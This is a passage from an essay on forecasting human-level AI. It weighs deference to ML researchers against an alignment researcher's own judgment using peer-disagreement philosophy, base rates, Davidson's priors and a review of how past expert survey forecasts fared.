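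Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru. Suppose the researcher learns in confidence that a company's unreleased model has passed a private version of the benchmark. The panel gave a 40% chance of a public pass, so out of 100 such situations it would expect 40 passes and 60 failures. If it would expect a private success like this one before 30 of the 40 passes and 6 of the 60 failures, its updated probability of a public pass is 30/(30 + 6) = 83%.

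But the panel's members may have seen many impressive private results followed by failure. If they would expect such a result before 30 of the passes and 30 of the failures, the updated probability of a pass is only 50%. Elga's rule requires her to use their assessment of her evidence, which may be much less favorable than her own, so she should ask them for it if she can.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even toward good advisers. For example, if a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, it would be reasonable to conclude that the forecaster had gone mad instead of believing the forecast.

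Philosophers also disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons when she consults someone who knows better. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's belief should replace them. Suppose an authority is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and I overrule it in ten cases out of a hundred because my own reasons seem strong. If the authority was right in seven of those ten, I lose seven correct answers and gain three, so my score falls to 86%. Overruling the authority only helps if I can tell which of its answers are mistaken, which I usually can't.

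Jennifer Lackey replies that people who set aside all their own reasons have no basis for recognising an outrageous answer or choosing between authorities who disagree. She compares a good expert to an adviser, whose opinion we weigh as evidence together with everything else we know.

Zagzebski's argument is persuasive where we know the authority's success rate. A newcomer to a laboratory, for example, should probably just follow the senior engineer's advice on setting up a training run. Nobody knows ML researchers' success rate at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and they disagree widely among themselves, so Lackey's account fits much better here.

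### Disagreement between equals

If neither side has proved more reliable, the alignment researcher might treat ML researchers as her peers, meaning she thinks they are as likely as she is to be right when they disagree. Elga argues for the equal weight view, that people should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own.

In Elga's argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races. They start out thinking they are equally good at it, and nobody tells them the official results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After many disagreements, that friend could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge, without checking the result of a single race. Elga finds this absurd, which seems right.

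The view does not always require people who disagree to meet in the middle. If two people split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably think the second has made a mistake. On this view, how far she should move toward the other answer depends on how likely she would have thought she was to be right, before doing the sum, if they disagreed in this way.

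Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the principle behind such cases Independence. When I assess how much someone's opinion about a claim should move me, I must not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own opinion. Otherwise I could dismiss any number of experts by saying that I am right, so they must be wrong.

Under Independence, an alignment researcher can discount ESPAI's answers only for reasons she could give whatever she believed about timelines. The answers' heavy dependence on wording is such a reason, but the fact that her own model gives an earlier date is not.

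Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%, and one says 20% while the other says 80%. The equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, tells both to move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. The problem is worse if both misread the evidence, one saying 70% and the other 90%. The view then tells both to settle on 80%, and Kelly doubts that two unreasonable opinions can become a reasonable one just because the peers have learned of each other's opinions and averaged them.

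On Kelly's total evidence view, what someone should believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions of those who have examined it, and the balance varies from case to case. Kelly therefore also rejects what Elga calls the right-reasons view, on which whoever has judged the evidence correctly may ignore the other person. Suppose a mathematician finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues independently, and each tells her it is unsound. She should become less confident, because she can't confirm independently of her own judgment that she is the one who is right, but the proof still counts for a lot.

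Christensen replies that moving toward a peer is the correct response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, but doesn't excuse earlier mistakes. The two people who settle on 80% have responded properly to each other but are still unreasonable, because they misread the original evidence. Christensen adds that giving a peer equal weight need not mean averaging. If I am 92% confident after allowing for my own fallibility, and a peer reaches 91% in the same way, each of us has gained a check on our reasoning and could reasonably go above 92%.

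The dispute is unresolved. *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a later defence of moving one's beliefs toward those of one's peers, argues that this policy probably follows if evidence about our own fallibility should affect our other beliefs at all. The paper leaves open whether such evidence should affect them.

The disagreement matters less for timelines than for mathematics. Kelly's mathematician has a proof, which is about the strongest evidence there could be, while a forecaster has a few trend lines and debatable assumptions about how far they extend. A forecaster who misreads this evidence will usually feel as sure as one who reads it correctly. When first-hand evidence is this weak, the opinions of other informed people should count for a lot, even on Kelly's view.

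Elga offers a way to keep a minority view. Two friends with opposite politics may disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of the terminally ill. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these related questions, so neither regards the other as a peer about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require them to compromise. A researcher who thinks ML authors are wrong about scaling, AI agents and the automation of research could use the same argument to keep her own timeline, and they could use it against her. But many of these questions about AI, unlike questions about souls, get answered within a few years, so she should check who was right about them before she decides that the ML authors aren't her peers.

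### How modest to be

Gregory Lewis distinguishes the credence a person reaches by their own judgment from the credence they hold after also considering other people's views. He defends a much stronger form of deference, strong epistemic modesty, which holds that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any one equally capable person, and less than an expert's.

In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%. Adam has no better grounds than the outsider for favouring his own view, so he should say 60% too. The case for modesty gets stronger with more people, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If 100 people make unbiased, independent estimates, the typical error of their average is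 a tenth of the typical individual error.

Lewis also asks people who think they have found the experts unreliable, "How are you better?" At most, showing that ML researchers forecast badly makes them no more credible than someone with no record at all. If the alignment researcher thinks she has a decisive argument they have missed, she should show it to them and see whether they change their minds. Lewis compares even good contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. A contrarian idea can therefore be worth a research project even if it is probably false.

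The best reply is that choosing whom to defer to already takes judgement about the subject. Lewis discusses the example of someone in the early 1940s wondering whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. They could have asked experts on explosives, who would probably have said no, or physicists on the Manhattan Project, who would have said yes. To choose the physicists, they had to realise that the question was about nuclear physics. The date of human-level AI could similarly be a question for ML researchers, economists, people who study the chip industry or professional forecasters.

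Lewis accepts the difficulty and suggests looking at which group changes its mind after hearing from the other. By that test, the survey's move toward earlier dates since 2022 favours the safety community, but only weakly, because the respondents may have been reacting to ChatGPT and not to anyone's arguments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, argues against epistemic modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). One of the book's arguments is that experts are most likely to fail where nobody who could fix a mistake would gain by doing so. This plausibly describes long-range AI forecasting, since a conference author whose forecast for human-level AI is wrong by thirty years will lose neither money nor reputation.

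Yudkowsky objects more generally that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. People spend about a third of their lives asleep and, while dreaming, often believe they are awake. If I could take into account only that I believe I am awake, I would have to give a one-in-three chance that I am dreaming now. But I have much more detailed evidence, and a dreamer's inability to use it properly doesn't stop me from using it. Similarly, someone who has practised calibration and learned to avoid common errors should count that training when judging her own reliability, even though cranks also think well of their methods.

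Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He became more hesitant to disagree with a colleague, Anna Salamon, after he spent about two months on a teaching script that she had advised against and that then failed. He deferred to her because she had been right when he overruled her objections, not because of her credentials or how many people agreed with her.

This approach is risky because people find it very easy to conclude that the experts are incompetent and that they themselves are not. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of Yudkowsky's own book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), warns that a sloppy thinker will find a broken system behind every expert opinion, whether or not there is one. A review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria*, agrees that people misuse the outside view to dismiss theory but argues that Yudkowsky goes too far in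 attacking it.

Yudkowsky also says that modesty would deserve serious attention if its advocates outperformed everyone else. Forecasting tournaments come close to meeting this condition, because the pooled forecasts of many people have beaten almost every individual. But superforecasters have good reason to trust themselves over most other participants, because they have seen their own scores on questions that everyone answered. An alignment researcher who wants to answer Lewis's question needs the same kind of evidence, which an ML researcher could check without first accepting her model of AI progress.

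## Can an outside view forecast an event without precedent?

Nobody has a track record of correctly predicting when human-level AI will arrive, so alignment researchers and ML researchers can't settle their disagreement by comparing past accuracy. They could instead look at how long other ambitious projects took, and neither side would have to accept the other's model of AI progress. Planners have used this method successfully for decades, but on projects that resemble many earlier ones.

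### Why outside views work for ordinary projects

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the best-known example in a 1993 paper. In the 1970s Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. The members' estimates of how much longer the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others', recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

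People who plan a project usually imagine the steps they know about. Delays come from illness, lost funding, quarrels and many other causes. Each is too unlikely to include in the plan, but some will almost certainly occur. The durations of past projects already include such delays, so a planner can allow for them without predicting any of them.

An outside view needs enough past projects that one odd case doesn't determine the forecast, and those projects must resemble the new one in whatever makes projects slow. They must also be over, whether they succeeded or not. If the curriculum expert had recalled only the successful teams, Kahneman would have missed the 40% chance of never finishing. Human-level AI falls far short of these conditions, because there has been only one attempt to build it and that attempt is still under way.

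### Which past cases count

When an event has no exact precedent, a forecaster can draw on partly similar cases, but then has to choose which similarities matter. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old client will die within ten years. The rate is 10% for all 60-year-olds, 20% for those who smoke and 5% for those who run marathons, and this client does both. The insurer could look only at 60-year-old marathon runners who smoke, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate.

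Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says it arises whenever we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that all the main theories of probability face a version of it, though many philosophers think it refutes only frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within some class. He includes subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. The alignment researcher therefore can't avoid the problem by calling her 80% a personal opinion, since she still has to decide which past events should inform it.

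Insurers cope with the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions and can check whether about 20% of the clients they gave a 20% chance of dying died. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) develops this idea for statistical systems that make many predictions at once, but the solution doesn't extend to a single case.

People often compare predictions of human-level AI with failed predictions about technology. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on a small dataset, which found that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. This record is a good reason to suspect overconfidence in anyone who names a date. It is weaker evidence that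 the date is far off, because until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it whose deadline has passed will have failed, even if success is only a year away.

Others compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Factory owners were slow to reorganise around electric motors that already existed, so the comparison is much more useful for estimating how long AI will take to affect the economy than for estimating when anyone will build human-level AI.

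The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with the two great jumps in the growth rate of the world economy. By his rough estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years once they farmed and every 15 years after they industrialized. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But only two jumps, thousands of years apart, hardly narrow down the date of a third.

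### Seventy years without success

A forecaster who distrusts all these comparisons can try to use only the length of the search so far. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun had the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before the first day, every value between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

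For AI, each year of research since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956 counts as a trial that could have produced human-level AI. After 70 failures, the chance of another failure next year is 71/72. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. In general, after *n* failures the chance of success within the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

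Davidson (2021) identified two serious problems with this calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

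The length of a trial hardly matters today, since monthly trials also give about 12% for the next ten years. But the unreasonable optimism about the first year still inflates that figure. Davidson corrected for this by choosing a lower chance of success in the first trial, 1/*N*, based on reference classes. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2.

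The table applies this formula to the ten years from the end of 2026, using first-year chances that Davidson drew from different classes.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |
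| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |

Davidson considered the goals of scientific fields the most relevant class. The report lists 11 that researchers achieved, after a median of 75 years, but choosing famous successes makes such goals look easier than they are. Mathematical conjectures have the best data of any class, but proving one probably has little in common with building human-level AI. For the limit on transformative technologies, Davidson assumed there have been two so far. All these choices are debatable, and the answers in the table differ by a factor of more than twenty.

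Under Davidson's formula, if the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, 70 years of failure also reduce the annual chance only to 1/370. Someone who now thinks success in the next decade is extremely unlikely therefore can't base most of that pessimism on the failures. They must think that, even in 1956, people should have expected the project to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Counting effort instead of years

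A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1965, with far better computers. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. If that total grows by 10% a year, each year contains nearly ten trials. Another measure is the percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

As a rough example, suppose the computing power behind the largest systems has doubled 70 times since 1956, or once a year on average, and each doubling is a trial. Sarma and colleagues report that this computing power has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If that continues, the next ten years will contain 20 to 26 doublings instead of ten. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of success of 22% to 27% instead of 12%, and a first-trial chance of 1/300 gives 5% to 7% instead of 2.6%. If investors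 stop paying for larger systems, there will be fewer trials and these probabilities will fall.

In 2021 Davidson's central estimates of the probability of human-level AI by 2036 were 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting computing power. Davidson gave each method a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that nobody ever succeeds, which produced an overall estimate of 8%. Other choices Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

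One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, objected that AI research had no clear "first trial" and called the approach useless. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort required. In models where researchers must complete several steps in order, the chance of success starts much lower, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simpler method's estimate. This is a good reply to complaints about the mathematics, but the choice of a starting probability remains just as subjective.

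Events since 2021 have exposed a larger weakness. The method takes account of how much effort has gone into AI, but the only result it includes is whether human-level AI exists yet. If each calendar year is one trial and the first-year chance is 1/300, the six years from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026 lowered the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370, because they count as six more failures whatever AI systems learned to do in that time.

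Davidson acknowledged this limitation, and in 2021 thought that it made the near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were then so far from human-level. Lowering them for that reason is much harder to justify now. Forecasters who account for recent progress have moved their dates much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition is easier to satisfy than most. By 2023 Davidson had also built a model in which AI speeds up AI research, which requires the kind of detail that the earlier method left out.

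### What "outside view" has come to mean

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped build the AI Futures Project's model, thinks people should stop using the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he argues that outside views would work much better for studying a takeoff, a rapid rise from human-level AI to something far more capable, if there had already been many takeoffs. He was answering someone who claimed that we can only study a takeoff using outside views, because nobody has ever seen one, and he calls this reasoning backwards.

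Kokotajlo's main complaint in the essay is that people now use "outside view" for very different methods. He had heard it applied to reference classes, trend extrapolation, averages of several methods, corrections for a suspected bias, deference to a large group, and simple distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. People used "inside view" for detailed causal models, but also for deference to a few trusted individuals. They applied both terms to Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

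This confusion matters for deference because adopting ESPAI's date counts as an outside view in the loose sense. Studies showing that reference classes improve project plans are not evidence that conference authors can predict when human-level AI will arrive. They also don't support trend extrapolation, which forecasters should judge by its record on AI questions.

A later review on the same page defended the term "outside view". The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" without making them worthless, and said that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their predictions. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that just asking people what they mean would be sensible, but stood by the stronger recommendation.

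Base rates can still curb overconfidence when the reference class is poor, because a forecaster who starts from one has to say how strong the other evidence must be. Laplace's rule gives a 15/86, or 17%, chance of human-level AI in the next fifteen years, and a first-year chance of 1/300 gives 4%. To get from 17% to 80%, the alignment researcher needs evidence that is about 19 times as likely if human-level AI arrives in that period as if it does not. To get there from 4%, she needs evidence that is about 98 times as likely. If all her evidence comes from one trend line, she should doubt that it is so strong.

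The same test applies to the mainstream forecast. A 40% chance within fifteen years requires evidence that is about 3 or 16 times as likely if human-level AI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. Mainstream researchers have also moved well away from the base rate, so the alignment researcher would be mistaken to treat their survey answers as a neutral starting point. She can reasonably ask what evidence moved them and why it moved them less than it moved her.

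### Two uses of history

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential case for expecting AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products and reorganising firms and institutions around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Engineers took decades to develop self-driving cars, for example, partly because a car has to drive on real roads to reveal its mistakes, and an unreliable car can't safely do much of that.

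Early figures on the use of AI fit this view. Narayanan's slides for a 2025 World Bank conference report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used models that reason before answering on a given day, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them.

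These figures concern the use of AI, though, and the alignment researcher wants to forecast its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. An ML researcher who cites "AI as Normal Technology" as a reason to expect human-level AI late in the century has misunderstood the paper.

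The opposing argument is that AI could automate AI research, whereas no earlier general-purpose technology could automate the research that improved it. Electric motors helped factories make more motors, but people still had to invent better ones. If AI systems can do the inventing, each improvement supplies more and better researchers to work on the next.

Whether this produces an explosion depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their first doubling in research ability takes a year. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work, a workforce with twice the ability finishes it in 1.5/2 = 0.75 years, or nine months. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the previous one, and any number of doublings takes less than 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 years in total. Physical limits would eventually end the process,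 but perhaps only after enormous progress.

If each doubling requires 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and progress slows down. Progress can also slow down if each doubling requires only 1.5 times as much work. Suppose a shortage of chips for experiments means that twice the research ability gets the work done only 1.4 times as fast. The second doubling then takes 1.5/1.4 of a year, or almost 13 months. Small differences in quantities that nobody has measured well can therefore determine whether the model predicts an explosion or a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that the results of Davidson's later model depend mostly on uncertain assumptions about how quickly and how far AI can automate research.

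Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI's improvements to its own technical design can't remove external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They said in 2025 that the field was nowhere near such self-improvement, but conceded in a footnote that if researchers achieved it, their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the possibility more prominence in a November restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

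Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for this gap is an experiment they ran with a larger group, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

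The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different company's model and software and saw nearly all the same failures.

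This is direct evidence that in August 2026 leading agents could not take over a whole research project. But it covers only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The result supported a view that several of the experimenters held publicly, although they released much of the material so that others could check it. They left newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, for later experiments.

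AI can also speed up research without managing whole projects. If engineering takes 60% of a research team's time and agents reduce that to almost nothing, the team works up to 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. It can't go faster until agents also take over some of the remaining 40%, which includes choosing questions and recognising dead ends. In November 2026, METR assessed Anthropic and attributed most of a recent speed-up to AI's help with research, which is consistent with partial automation. We can't tell from this assessment or the calculation above whether agents will soon automate the remaining work too.

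Both uses of history are partly right. Hospitals and courts will probably take a long time to reorganise around AI, as factories did around electricity, and better models alone won't change that. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. The comparison with electricity is therefore weakest for AI research, where faster progress would also do the most to bring human-level AI sooner. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives little reassurance to an alignment researcher whose theory must be ready before AI companies automate their research.

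### What the lack of precedent does to deference

Experts lose much of their advantage in forecasting when an event has no precedent. An ML researcher may know much better than an outsider why a particular agent fails at research, but can't tell from that how many more failures of this kind must be fixed to get from today's agents to human-level AI.

The alignment researcher's own model has the same problem. It may fit every measurement of AI progress so far and still be wrong by decades, because the measurements don't show how hard the last stages will be. If she dismisses the survey because the event has no precedent, she should be similarly less confident in her own date. The same goes for an ML author who rejects her forecast because nothing like it has ever happened. Expecting AI to develop like earlier technologies also means choosing a reference class, and that choice needs as much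 defence as a prediction of explosive progress.

An alignment researcher can still defer on parts of the question that have precedents. If the date she forecasts depends on agents learning to run their own experiments within two years, an ML researcher who has watched agents attempt this can probably judge better than she can whether they will. She can adopt that estimate without changing the rest of her model or accepting the same person's guess about 2047.

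## How accurate have ML researchers' forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but AI researchers have made many predictions about narrower achievements that can now be checked. In the most famous early predictions, researchers expected progress decades too soon, while in some recent survey answers they expected it decades too late.

### Early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Simon's 1965 prediction about machines doing all human work was even further off. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the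 problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

People still quote these predictions because they failed so badly, which makes them poor evidence of what a typical researcher of the time expected. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a broader collection of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

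Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 research could show that experts and amateurs predicted similar dates for human-level AI, but nobody will know which group came closer until it exists. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that the philosopher Émile Torres cites this research as showing that AI experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's, but that conclusion is too strong.

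### Grading the survey milestones

ESPAI allows a better test because it asks about specific tasks, 32 of which appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Scott Alexander's 2023 blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the respondents' median predicted dates for these tasks with what AI systems had done.

The 2016 respondents did well. By Alexander's count, six milestones arrived earlier than predicted and six were late, including some that nobody had reached by 2023. AI systems transcribed speech and wrote simple Python code four or five years early, but did not fold laundry as well as people by 2021. Respondents picked the right year for winning at poker (2019) and for writing a good high-school history essay (2023). The only milestone outside their 90% range was beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still could not do. A strict count from the table of dates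 gives eight late milestones, three of them late by a year or less. By either count, the respondents had no strong bias toward early or late dates.

The 2022 respondents, only about 6% of whom had also taken part in 2016, did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted, and none arrived on time or later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

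AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey. It won at poker in 2019 and learned to group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python code in 2021, but the median respondent in 2022 expected these achievements in 2025 or later. AI Impacts still asked about them because it kept each round nearly identical so that it could compare the answers. Alexander considers whether respondents saw a milestone on the list, assumed that nobody had reached it, and doubted their own knowledge.

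ChatGPT's release tests this excuse. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* closed on August 3, 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT met five milestones that no AI had met before, such as answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years.

The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the error slightly worse. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year. Everything ChatGPT could do in November was already feasible by that definition during the survey, so the right answer to all five questions was zero years.

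Even so, nine early milestones are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they seem. If we leave out the three that AI had already reached, at least five of the remaining 29 came before the year by which respondents had given them a 10% chance. A calibrated group would expect about three of 29 to come that early. Five is not far above that, and ChatGPT accounts for most of the five, so respondents may have made one large mistake about language models instead of many separate ones. But this comparison favors the respondents, because by 2023 milestones had had only about a year to arrive too early, and others still could.

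Alexander also found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did. A correlation of 1 would mean they predicted the order exactly, and 0 would mean their predicted order was no help. Alignment researchers can therefore learn very little from the 2022 survey about which abilities AI will gain first.

### Naming a distance that sounds reasonable

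Alexander suggests an explanation for why one group did so well and a similar group did so badly six years later. Respondents may choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, rather than forecast a date, and give about the same number whenever they are asked. If people always say "seven years" and AI masters the task in 2023, those who answered in 2016 turn out to be right and those who answered in 2022 are wrong by six years, although both groups reasoned in the same way.

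If respondents had simply kept their earlier dates, the predictions would not have moved between 2016 and 2022. If they had always named the same distance, every date would have moved six years later. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two. (The mean moved only about one year, because respondents brought three milestones much closer. They moved publishable theorems 29 years earlier, success in the Putnam mathematics competition 24 years earlier and a bestselling novel 14 years earlier.)

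The answers also cluster on round numbers. In Alexander's table for 2022, 16 of the 32 medians are exactly five years away and another six are exactly ten. Translating as well as a fluent amateur, assembling any Lego set and winning the Putnam are unlikely to have all been exactly five years from feasibility. The clustering also helps explain the low correlation, since half the tasks have the same date and so aren't ranked against each other.

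Moving a predicted date later can be reasonable. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years, and it is still 6.6 years if six years pass without the event. Someone who thinks progress depends on unpredictable breakthroughs could therefore sensibly keep predicting the same wait. But this reasoning can't justify forecasting future dates for milestones that AI had already reached, and it fits poorly with language models, which had been getting visibly better at many of these tasks since 2020.

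Respondents do react to prominent news. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, their forecast dates for the tasks moved a year earlier on average, whereas they would have moved about a year later if respondents had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. Over the longer period, however, most dates still drifted later. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier.

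The explanation works less well for human-level AI, because the forecast distance has not stayed constant. The even-odds date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median of 2040 to 2050, roughly 30 years away, and a 90% chance by 2075. A 2017 post on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, called the later dates in the first ESPAI round confusing, because almost everyone agreed that AI had progressed faster than expected since the older survey. It suggested that the older sample had included more people from unconventional branches of AI. Müller and Bostrom had also asked about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply.

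Asking researchers about progress they have seen may produce better forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating each answer at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 when respondents were asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 for the full automation of labour. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been slower. If that acceleration continues, 19 years is too long. Nobody can check how accurate this method is yet, but it makes more use of what ML researchers know than asking them to name a year.

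### What has happened since

The largest errors have been in mathematics. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected AI to need more than ten years for only six of 39 tasks. They expected the longest waits for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals (22 years) and solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years).

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so it had clearly reached the milestone for publishable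 theorems too.

The respondents expected the wait to last about 29 years, and it lasted 21 months. A median doesn't tell us what chance they gave to such an early success. If we assume that the chance was the same each year, a median of 29 years implies about 4% within 21 months. An event to which someone gives 4% does sometimes happen, but this one came after a year in which respondents seem to have become more pessimistic. Their 2023 answer of 27 years pointed to 2050, four years earlier than the 2024 answer. (The two figures may come from different ways of averaging, so the change is less certain than the size of the miss.)

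The answers about the Putnam competition were much better. The median date was 2051 in the 2016 survey but 2027 in the 2022 survey. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best human score was 90. The 2022 median was only about two years too late, though respondents also gave 2027 for half the other tasks.

Respondents also seem to have done better on software, with an error of about two years rather than 28. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents now do work of this kind. In a 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, agents did all the engineering for two AI research projects, although reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

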